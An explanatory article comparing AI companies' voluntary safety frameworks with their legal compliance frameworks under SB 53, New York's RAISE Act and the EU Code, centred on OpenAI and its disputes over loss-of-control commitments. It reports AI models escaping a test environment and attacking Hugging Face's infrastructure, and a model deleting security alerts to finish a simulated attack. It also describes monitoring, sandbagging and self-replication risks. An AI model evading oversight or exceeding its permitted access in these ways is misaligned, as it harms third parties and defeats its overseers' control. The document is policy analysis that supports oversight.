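# The July 2026 paper on "orphan risks" in AI companies' safety and compliance frameworks, written with Claude Fable 5

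## The paper and the two kinds of document it compares

In July 2026 a researcher published a paper on "orphan risks" in the documents AI companies publish about the dangers of their models. The researcher compared companies' safety frameworks with their compliance frameworks to see what the differences reveal about which risks each company puts first. The paper was written as an experiment in using Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's language model, as a research and writing partner. Its text did not turn up in searches, so its author, title, findings and definition of an orphan risk remain unknown. The comparisons below come from the companies' documents and the laws that apply to them, not from the paper.

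A safety framework is a company's own policy on how it tests for and limits severe risks from its most capable models. A compliance framework is a document a company publishes to show how it meets a law or an official code on advanced AI. Some large developers now have both. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote for California's law. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework and a Frontier Governance Framework. Each company therefore has two lists of dangers for the same models, and the lists may differ. On the most natural reading of the paper's question, an orphan risk is one that a company covers in one framework but not the other.

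The phrase "orphan risks" predates the 2026 paper. Arizona State University's *Orphan risks* (2020), a post for entrepreneurs, used it for risks that conventional risk management handles badly, often because they arise between a new technology and the society around it. That meaning is broader and does not depend on comparing two documents. It is unknown whether the 2026 paper took the phrase from the post.

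### How companies came to have two documents

Safety frameworks came first, and no law required them. In the usual design, a company picks a kind of harm, such as help with building a biological weapon, and describes a capability threshold, the level of model ability at which that harm becomes a serious prospect. The company tests its new models against the threshold, and if a model reaches it, the framework requires further safeguards: filters on what users can get from the model, tighter security around its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy), or a delay in release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a nonprofit that tests advanced models, found that most of the policies also have features such as a timetable for testing, some form of internal and external oversight, and a procedure for updating the policy.

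Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. OpenAI released its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind released its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Most of the other frameworks resulted from a summit in Seoul that same month. Thirteen more developers, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Samsung Electronics and China's Zhipu.ai, joined those three there in promising to publish a framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025.

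The Seoul promise covered "severe risks" but did not list them, so each company chose its own, which is one reason the frameworks differ so much. METR points out that NVIDIA and Cohere wrote frameworks about risks in particular fields of use, not only catastrophic risks. Counts of the frameworks also vary. Sixteen companies made the promise in Seoul and GovAI counts twelve frameworks, so by its count at least four of those companies had not produced one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, counts more than a dozen. This small difference probably reflects what each organization accepted as a framework.

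Documents written to meet legal requirements first appeared in 2025. The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and heavier duties on those whose models carry systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Because the Act is vague about how companies must meet these duties, the EU published a Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, which companies may sign to show that they comply. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* (2025) describes its three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies whose models carry systemic risk, and it requires each of them to write a framework for identifying and reducing risks throughout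 a model's life.

California followed in September 2025 with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe, among other things, the company's safeguards and how it sets capability thresholds, uses outside assessors, secures model weights, and manages the risk from models it uses only internally, including the risk that such a model gets around the company's oversight.

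Anyone who had read the voluntary policies would recognise most of that list. GovAI describes the safety frameworks as a foundation for regulation, including California's, and framework writing has since borrowed from regulation in turn. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model document for an imaginary developer, draws mainly on the EU Code's safety chapter and only secondarily on companies' existing policies. Because the two kinds of document share sources, a company's two frameworks can be expected to overlap heavily, and a reader learns little from finding that they do. The differences are more informative, though there will usually be only a few.

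A document's title doesn't reliably show which kind it is. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework is the safety framework it published after Seoul, while OpenAI uses the same title for a document separate from its safety framework. SB 53 doesn't prevent a developer from offering its existing policy as the framework the law requires, so a company may also publish one document for both purposes, which leaves no gap to measure.

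Some newer documents fit neither kind well. In October 2026 the White House and several leading AI companies released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls it a voluntary path toward a standard of self-regulation and welcomes it in many respects, but says other questions about governing these systems remain open. A company that writes a document to honour this commitment will be answering to a government, though no law requires it to. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte have also proposed a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes it as essentially a federal version of the California and New York laws, with public safety frameworks, incident reports and a definition of catastrophic risk.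 If it passed, companies would have another law to write for.

### The risks that each law and the Code cover

SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" more narrowly than the phrase suggests. A danger must satisfy all three parts of the definition.

1. There is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will contribute materially to a harm.
2. The harm is the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it, from a single incident.
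3. The harm comes about because the model does one of the following: it gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon; it acts with no meaningful human oversight and carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or it evades the control of its developer or user.

The law then excludes information that anyone could find in much the same form from a source other than another AI model. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government and harm from a larger software system in which the model played no material part.

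The words "single incident" exclude harm that builds up across many small events, however large the total. A model that contributed to a thousand deaths over a year, one at a time, would not meet the test. The clause on cyberattacks concerns attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang uses a model as an assistant, with a person choosing the targets and approving each step, the attack is hard to fit anywhere in the list, even if the damage passes $1 billion. Most safety frameworks treat help to human attackers as a central part of the cyber problem, so a company could write "cyber" in both of its documents and mean different things by it.

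New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 people dead or seriously injured or $1 billion in damages. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments of early 2026 brought it close to California's text, including the threshold of 50 people and the list of ways the harm can arise. The two states can therefore be treated as one when listing risks. They differ on penalties and on the deadline for reporting an incident, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, or 24 hours in California if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

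The EU took another route. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk has no body count. It refers to risks that are specific to the most capable models, that have a significant impact on the Union's market, and that can spread at scale, with effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code of Practice makes this more concrete by specifying four risks that every signatory must assess:

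- CBRN weapons, meaning that a model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier or worse.
- Loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence, meaning that a model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for instance on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation, meaning that a model enables the deliberate distortion of what people believe or do, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

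Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond these four, under the Act's broad headings of health, safety, security, rights and society. The company has discretion over any additional risks.

| | SB 53 (and the RAISE Act as amended) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Covered, as expert-level help | Covered, including accidents |
| Cyberattacks | Covered if the model acts without meaningful human oversight | Covered, including help to human attackers |
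| Serious crimes by a model acting alone | Covered | Not among the four |
| Loss of control | Covered, as evading the control of developer or user | Covered |
| Harmful manipulation | Not covered | Covered |
| Size of harm | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion, in one incident | No fixed figure |

The row on harmful manipulation shows the clearest difference between the American and European lists. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists the Code's four risks alongside the three kinds of threat on which the industry's Frontier Model Forum has concentrated: CBRN threats, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour. Apart from manipulation, the two lists are nearly the same. A company that wrote one compliance framework for California and another for Brussels could therefore have a gap between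 those two documents, whatever its safety framework covered, so anyone counting orphan risks has to specify which law the compliance framework was written to meet.

### What is in force in December 2026, and what a breach costs

California's law has been in force since 1 January 2026. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce it, by suing for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A large developer violates the law if it fails to publish a framework, report an incident, or follow the framework it published. The state can therefore sue a company for neglecting a safeguard described in its legal document, whereas describing the same safeguard in a voluntary policy carries much less risk.

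The risk there is smaller, but not zero. SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, or about how they manage it, unless the statement was in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A company that promised tests in its safety framework and never ran them could face legal action under that provision. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still describes itself as "our voluntary framework". That is accurate about the origin of the duties, but since January 2026 a voluntary promise about catastrophic risk can have legal consequences in California.

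How strictly these requirements will apply in practice is unsettled. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published a year after SB 53 passed, argues that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and around the world.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Penalties will be up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the bill that the legislature first passed. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute's comparison of state laws, treats Illinois as the third state in the group, with legislation that also focuses on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Unlike the other two laws, it requires independent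 audits. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to commission audits of their compliance from 1 January 2028 and publish summaries. An auditor would have reason to ask why a risk appears in one of a company's documents and not in another, which hardly anyone is paid to do as of December 2026.

In the EU, the duties on providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine providers for breaking the Act, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Code is voluntary, and Meta, for example, declined to sign it. A company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it meets the same duties, and the Commission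 can take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

The European maximum is much higher than the American ones. For a company with turnover of €500 million, about where California's "large" category begins, 3% of turnover is €15 million, some fifteen times the California maximum for a single violation. For a company with turnover of €20 billion, it is €600 million. California's penalties can add up over several violations, but it would take hundreds to reach that sum. If fear of penalties shapes what companies write, the effect should be stronger in the documents they write for the EU.

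An incident in July 2026 shows how much the wording of these laws matters. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* notes that OpenAI disclosed the events to the public and to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for such models, and that recent assessments suggest the American state laws may be poorly equipped for such events. The text of SB 53 supports those assessments. It requires developers to report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. A separate provision covers models that deceive their own developer, but it exempts tests designed to elicit such behaviour. An alarming escape that injures nobody can therefore fall outside both provisions. As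 its title indicates, LawAI's piece does not assume that the European rules would reliably do better.

### Counting orphan risks

The comparison counts orphans, the risks that appear in only one of the two frameworks. In an invented example, a company's safety framework covers seven risks and its compliance framework covers four, with three risks in both. Four risks (7 − 3) are orphans because the company took them on voluntarily but left them out of the document it wrote for the law. One more (4 − 3) is an orphan because it appears in the legal document but not in the company's own policy. The two frameworks together cover eight different risks, five of which are orphans.

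It is better to report the two directions separately than to give a total of five, because they call for different explanations. Four risks are missing from the compliance framework, which may only mean that the law is narrow. It is odder that one risk is missing from the safety framework, since this means the company assesses it for a regulator but has not made it part of its own policy.

All of this assumes a definition of "covers", and the count depends heavily on which definition is used. Suppose the invented company's documents treat the eight risks as follows.

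| Risk | Safety framework | Compliance framework |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Threshold and safeguard | Threshold and safeguard |
| Chemical weapons | Threshold and safeguard | Absent |
| Nuclear weapons | Assessment only | Mention only |
| Cyberattacks | Threshold and safeguard | Threshold and safeguard |
| Loss of control | Assessment only | Threshold and safeguard |
| Automated AI research | Threshold and safeguard | Mention only |
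| Large-scale fraud | Assessment only | Absent |
| Harmful manipulation | Mention only | Assessment only |

A sensible middle rule is that a framework covers a risk if it commits the company to an assessment or a safeguard, but not if it only mentions the risk. This rule gives the figures above of seven, four and three. Chemical weapons, nuclear weapons, automated AI research and fraud are orphaned in one direction, and manipulation is orphaned in the other.

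Under a looser rule that counts any mention, the safety framework covers all eight risks and the compliance framework covers six, so only chemical weapons and fraud are orphans. Under a stricter rule, a risk counts only if the document has both a threshold and a safeguard for it. The safety framework then covers four risks and the compliance framework three, with two in both. That leaves three orphans, including loss of control, which was not an orphan under either of the other rules. Two papers using different rules could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether loss of control is an orphan risk at this company, and both could be right about the same two documents.

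The case for the middle rule is the strongest. Counting bare mentions is too lenient, because they take no effort and a long document will mention almost everything. The strict rule ignores real work, since a company may test for a danger every few months before anyone knows where to set a threshold. But the middle rule still leaves hard cases, such as a framework that says the company "may" run an assessment or promises to define one later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, found both practices common enough to matter. Discretionary language limits what a regulator can verify, and putting off the details limits what anyone can judge before the danger arrives. The paper concludes that the frameworks may work better as tools for a company's own learning than as a means of holding the company to account. On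 that evidence, a "may" should not count as a commitment, and a promise to specify something later should have its own category.

Another option is to grade coverage instead of giving yes-or-no answers. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, did this for a set of company policies and laws, on a scale where a score of about 1 means that the document mentions a risk and higher scores mean more substance. Alignment and control, the best-covered group of risks, averaged only 1.04 over the whole set. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy scored 2.3 on the same group, the joint highest figure in the table. A yes-or-no rule that accepts mentions would count a text that scored 1 and a text that scored 2.3 as both covering the risk, and would hide the difference between them, which is probably the most interesting thing about them. But grades rest on a reader's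 judgement, and a second reader might give a 2 where the first gave a 1. Quoting the passage behind each grade would let others check it.

How finely the risks are divided matters as much as the rule for coverage. Suppose the middle rule is applied again, but with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons merged into a single risk, as in both the Code and SB 53. The safety framework then covers five risks and the compliance framework still covers four, with three in common, so the number of orphans missing from the compliance framework falls from four to two. But merging hides the fact that the invented company makes no legal commitment on chemical weapons. Conversely, a critic who wanted a large number could divide "cyberattacks" into a dozen kinds and find that most of them appear in only one document. It is probably fairest to fix the list in advance from a source outside the company, such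 as the Code's four risks plus the headings that recur across the industry, and use it for every company.

The documents also have to date from the same time. Anthropic issued six versions of its policy between September 2023 and April 2026, two of them within six weeks in the spring of 2026. If a compliance framework from one winter is compared with a safety framework from the following summer, a gap between them may exist only because the company changed its mind and updated one document before the other.

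Finally, the public version of a framework may be incomplete. SB 53 lets a company redact passages to protect trade secrets, its own security, public safety or national security, provided that it describes and justifies the redactions as far as those concerns allow. Signatories of the EU Code give their full framework to the AI Office and need to publish only a summary, and only if publication helps to assess or reduce the risks. Companies can also make commitments in other documents. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) follows a concern about a model's abilities from thresholds through testing and internal review to selective disclosure in a system card (the report that accompanies a model's release) or a risk report. A risk that is missing from a framework may appear in one of those reports, with test results. Anyone calling a risk an orphan should first check these other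 documents, and should state which version of each document they searched.

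## OpenAI: two frameworks and a dispute over loss of control

OpenAI's safety framework is the *Preparedness Framework*, whose second and current version dates from 15 April 2025. Its compliance framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, was published on 28 May 2026. The compliance framework serves as the company's "frontier AI framework" under SB 53 and, for the EU, as the public summary of a fuller document that the Code of Practice requires. The two frameworks agree closely on biological weapons and cyberattacks but much less on loss of control. In 2026, OpenAI faced two public accusations over how it had handled its promises on loss of control.

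### Tracked and research categories

The Preparedness Framework covers only severe harm, by which OpenAI means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. It divides dangerous capabilities into tracked categories, which trigger safeguards, and research categories, which don't have to.

OpenAI tracks three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research, including work on itself. It tests for them before every release that the framework covers. A capability must meet five conditions to join the list. OpenAI must be able to trace a plausible path from the capability to harm, and to measure the capability. The harm must be severe in the sense above. It must be new, in that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools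 of 2021. It must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

Each tracked category has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before deploying it. A model reaches "Critical" if it creates an unprecedented route to such harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development. When OpenAI wrote the current version of the framework, it had not worked out what safeguards Critical models would need, so for all three categories it promised to halt further development until it had done so.

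A model first goes through automated tests for which OpenAI has set warning scores in advance. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper testing. If it has crossed one, a Safeguards Report must set out each way the harm could occur, the protections against it, the evidence that they work, and the risk that remains. The group then makes a recommendation, but the company's leadership makes the final decision and, as Samadi points out, may accept the remaining risk. OpenAI also allows itself to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must announce the change, judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the competitor.

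The research categories are long-range autonomy (carrying out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction), sandbagging (doing worse on tests than in real use), autonomous replication and adaptation (surviving, copying itself and gathering resources while resisting shutdown), undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI promises to study these threats, work on ways to measure them, and share summaries of its findings where feasible. It sets no High or Critical thresholds for them. It lists a response for each, but only under the heading "Potential response", and some of the responses are thin. For example, the listed response to a model that can replicate itself is to make replication a tracked category, which would not in itself change the model.

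OpenAI says it made these placements because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and because the threat models for autonomy and replication are not yet mature enough for tracking. Persuasion is in neither group because OpenAI removed it from this version of the framework, as it announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

Loss of control has no category of its own. Parts of it fall under AI self-improvement, which OpenAI links to the difficulty of keeping human control, and under every research category except nuclear and radiological weapons. It is also the reason for the safeguards against a "misaligned" model, one that causes harm of its own accord rather than at a user's request. But only the High threshold in cybersecurity triggers those safeguards, as the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted. A model that reaches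 High in self-improvement needs only tighter security controls, which make the model harder to steal but do much less to constrain its behavior.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the word "ambiguous"

In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity, although OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says there was no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold. The release therefore tested the one clause in the framework that requires safeguards against misalignment.

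The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without those safeguards. The group argued that this broke both SB 53 and the company's own policy (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI replied that it was confident in its compliance.

OpenAI answered more fully in a note in the model's detailed safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*. It wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could give the impression that any internal deployment of a model with High cyber capability needs misalignment safeguards. OpenAI had meant to require them only for models that combine High cyber capability with long-range autonomy. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy, so on this reading the framework did not require the safeguards.

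The framework's text does not support this very well. The cybersecurity entry is a row in a table, with one column for the associated risk and another for the safeguards. The words "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appear in the risk column, in a passage about models that could get around OpenAI's monitoring. The safeguards column requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment, without that condition. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

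OpenAI's reading has some support in the separate entry for long-range autonomy. The potential response listed there is to require a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any tracked category. If High cyber capability were enough by itself to require a report, that entry would add nothing for cyber. But it would still add something for biology and self-improvement, where no other clause calls for such a report, so the plain reading doesn't make the entry redundant. OpenAI may well be right about what its drafters intended, but the text they wrote is stricter.

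OpenAI could have satisfied the stricter reading without conceding the point by writing a Safeguards Report and arguing in it that the model was not autonomous enough to do severe harm. The framework lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims that OpenAI can make in such a report about a misaligned model. Judging by the safety report, making that argument would have been difficult. OpenAI acknowledges there that it has no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relies on proxies, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. It also acknowledges that its monitoring of internal use, which reviews a model's actions only after the fact, would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report.

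The evidence about the model's autonomy was mixed. In simulated attacks on computer networks, it succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. In one, it set off security alerts, found a key in a log, used the key to get into the alert system, deleted the alerts and completed the attack. OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours. But the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios it was given by the security company Irregular. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low rates of covert action but stronger sabotage skills than in earlier models, and noted that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on what a model cannot do.

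OpenAI treated the model as having High cyber capability because it could not rule that out. It had no robust way to rule out long-range autonomy either, but it accepted the absence of evidence as enough to treat the model as lacking that capability. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cyber capability, the safeguards would probably have been required even under its own reading of the clause.

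California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no finding has become public. OpenAI promised to state its intended meaning more explicitly in future versions of the framework.

### What OpenAI wrote for the law

The Frontier Governance Framework followed less than four months later. OpenAI presented it as an application of relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to specific legal duties. That description is accurate for weapons and cyberattacks. The framework rates models in three tiers. For biological and chemical weapons, Tier 2 repeats the High threshold and Tier 3 the Critical threshold almost word for word, and the cyber tiers are nearly as close. However, the level of harm is far lower because OpenAI adopted SB 53's figures.

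The description fits less well for loss of control and harmful manipulation, two of the document's four headings. Both come from the EU Code's list, and neither is a tracked category in the Preparedness Framework.

The larger change is to the consequences of a rating. OpenAI attaches no particular safeguard to any tier. It makes one commitment for all four risks, labeled "general rule" in the table. It will assess the risk that remains after its safeguards, and if this exceeds an acceptable level, it will not deploy the model until further measures have reduced it. OpenAI does not define the acceptable level.

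| Risk | Preparedness Framework: trigger | Preparedness Framework: commitment | Frontier Governance Framework: trigger | Frontier Governance Framework: commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked. High: real help to a novice in making a known threat. Critical: help to an expert in making a new one, or a model that can do the whole job with lab tools | High: security controls, and misuse safeguards before release. Critical: halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards | Tiers 2 and 3, close copies of High and Critical | General rule |
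| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research category, no threshold | Refusal training and tests of it. Potential response: stronger safeguards, in consultation with the US government | Named, but Tiers 2 and 3 describe only biological and chemical threats | General rule, and more research on threat models |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked. High: automated attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automated discovery and use of flaws. Critical: the same against many hardened critical systems, without human help | High: security controls, misuse safeguards for release, misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. Critical: halt, as above | Tiers 2 and 3, close to High and Critical | General rule |
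| AI self-improvement | Tracked. High: equal to a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher. Critical: fully automated AI research | High: security controls. Critical: halt, as above | Named as a source of loss of control, with no threshold of its own | General rule |
| Loss of control | Not a category. Several research categories cover parts of it | Research. Potential responses include a misalignment safeguards report | Three tiers, mostly "exploratory" | General rule |
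| Harmful manipulation | Excluded | None | Named, with no tiers | General rule. OpenAI considers monitoring after release a better remedy than tests before it |

The tiers for loss of control are new. At Tier 1, a model completes complex tasks at a below-expert level and deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted situations. At Tier 2, it matches an expert on long tasks and can reliably evade detection, even when people monitor its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering). At Tier 3, it surpasses the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and can be so stealthy that monitoring cannot rule out that it is evading human control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory except where they concern self-improvement. The exception is puzzling because none of the three descriptions mentions AI research.

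The new document omits two of the Preparedness Framework's most demanding promises: to halt development at Critical, and to require misalignment safeguards at High cyber capability. The second was the clause at issue in February.

Loss of control is an orphan risk if only a commitment to an assessment or a safeguard counts as coverage. In the compliance framework, OpenAI states that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. The gap is in the less expected place, OpenAI's own policy, where the company promises only to research parts of the problem. Harmful manipulation also appears only in the compliance framework, but OpenAI describes its method for assessing that risk as still at an early stage, so this coverage counts as a promise to specify something later.

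No risk disappears completely in the other direction. Self-improvement comes closest, because it loses both of its thresholds and remains only as a cause of loss of control. It counts as an orphan if the list of risks gives it its own line, but not if the list consists of the Code's four headings.

OpenAI's two frameworks differ more in the consequences they attach to risks than in the risks they cover, and a count of orphans leaves out the consequences. Both frameworks cover biological weapons, but they would require different responses if a model became able to produce a novel pathogen without human help. The safety framework would require OpenAI to stop development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The compliance framework would only forbid deployment while the remaining risk was too high. If OpenAI built such a model and kept it in-house, it could comply with the compliance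 framework while violating the safety framework.

The compliance framework also covers internal models more narrowly. OpenAI applies its risk process to models it has deployed externally and "in some cases internally", where the danger is that a model gets around oversight. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were experimental and ran in a research environment, so it is doubtful that this process fully covered them.

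### Changes since July 2026

OpenAI does not appear to have revised either document since July 2026, although it has changed its practices a great deal. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a forthcoming model, Astra. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, OpenAI's first. In the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework again before any model reached that level. It seems not to have done so, and it described the safeguards for a Critical model in a blog post instead.

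The most detailed promises on loss of control are in another post, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). In it, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for deployment, and said that its largest planned run of this kind remained on hold. It now required monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in such training or in evaluations. The monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of flagging worrying activity. If it reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers.

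These are more concrete than anything on loss of control in either framework, but neither framework includes them. OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that went beyond the current Preparedness Framework and that it would "evolve" the document. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, posted in late September, gives early guidelines for structured arguments that a training run is safe. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify these guidelines. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, also a post, from 18 November, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. It is also unclear who now looks after the older framework. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which the company disputes.

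The evidence on the Frontier Governance Framework is more limited. As of 4 September, the automated tracker ConductAtlas (2026) had recorded changes only to the links to related articles on the framework's web page, but it does not monitor the document itself. OpenAI has promised to publish a changelog within 30 days of any material update, and no changelog has been found.

### The missing assessments for Astra

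In September 2026 the Midas Project made a new accusation, this time about the compliance framework. It claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Since May, OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a risk tier for any of them, and their system cards had no sections corresponding to the framework's four risks. The group emphasized loss of control because OpenAI had recently been warning about that danger and the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of it.

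OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It said that it publishes its findings in system cards, that the Preparedness Framework is the "foundation" of its approach, and that the newer document explains how its practices align with regulation. OpenAI had in fact assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under the Preparedness Framework and published the results.

Whether the charge is right depends on what OpenAI promised, which is less than the press coverage suggests. OpenAI promises to use tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and to publish "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reporting when a model launches. It does not explicitly promise to publish the tiers. Forlini describes a commitment to rate every new model in all four categories and to take different measures at each tier, but OpenAI's document has no tiers for manipulation and no list of measures by tier.

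On cyberattacks, OpenAI has a reasonable defence. Because Tier 3 closely follows the Critical threshold, anyone who reads that Astra is Critical for cybersecurity can work out its tier. The same is true for biological and chemical weapons, and there is no tier to publish for manipulation.

That argument does not work for loss of control, which has no equivalent rating in the older framework. OpenAI says in the newer framework that it currently estimates this risk. If it made that estimate for Astra, it should have published details at launch, and if it didn't, it departed from its own procedure. It may have given the assessment to the EU's AI Office in a confidential report, but that would not meet a promise to publish. OpenAI's best remaining argument is probably that its September post on Astra, which has a section on alignment and monitoring, counts as "other reporting". That would satisfy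 the wording of the promise only if the section gives details of an actual loss-of-control assessment. The Midas Project's complaint therefore looks strong on loss of control but weak on the other three risks.

The sums at stake are small. If each of the three releases counted as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

California has since sued OpenAI over a different issue, the attack on Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced the case in mid-November 2026 in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). According to the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of AI agents took part in the attack over about two and a half days. It alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped the test environment, and learned of the attack only when Hugging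 Face told it days later. The state alleges that OpenAI had meanwhile assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. No court has ruled on these allegations yet.

The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. SB 53 could still be part of the case, because the unfair competition law lets the state sue over business conduct that other laws forbid. But the Attorney General does not appear to have taken any public action on the missing assessments themselves.

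### The incentive to word a legal document narrowly

Both accusations rest on SB 53, which leaves a company largely free to choose its own safety rules but makes it liable for breaking them. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called this a low floor in February, when he told Nolan that a company could more or less adopt a plan of its choice and change it as needed. The liability also makes specific promises legally risky. In February, a single unconditional line in a table exposed OpenAI to a claim that it had broken state law. A vaguer line would have reduced that risk but given the public less protection.

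OpenAI's next document contains few such lines. It omits the disputed clause and the promise to halt development, and many of the remaining commitments carry qualifiers such as "appropriate", "practicable" and "may". Anyone who wanted to enforce the old clause under SB 53 today would first have to show that the Preparedness Framework is still part of the framework the law requires. That argument has some basis, because OpenAI writes that the two documents "together describe" its practices and refers readers to the older one for details of how it makes decisions. But the company has designated the newer document as its SB 53 framework.

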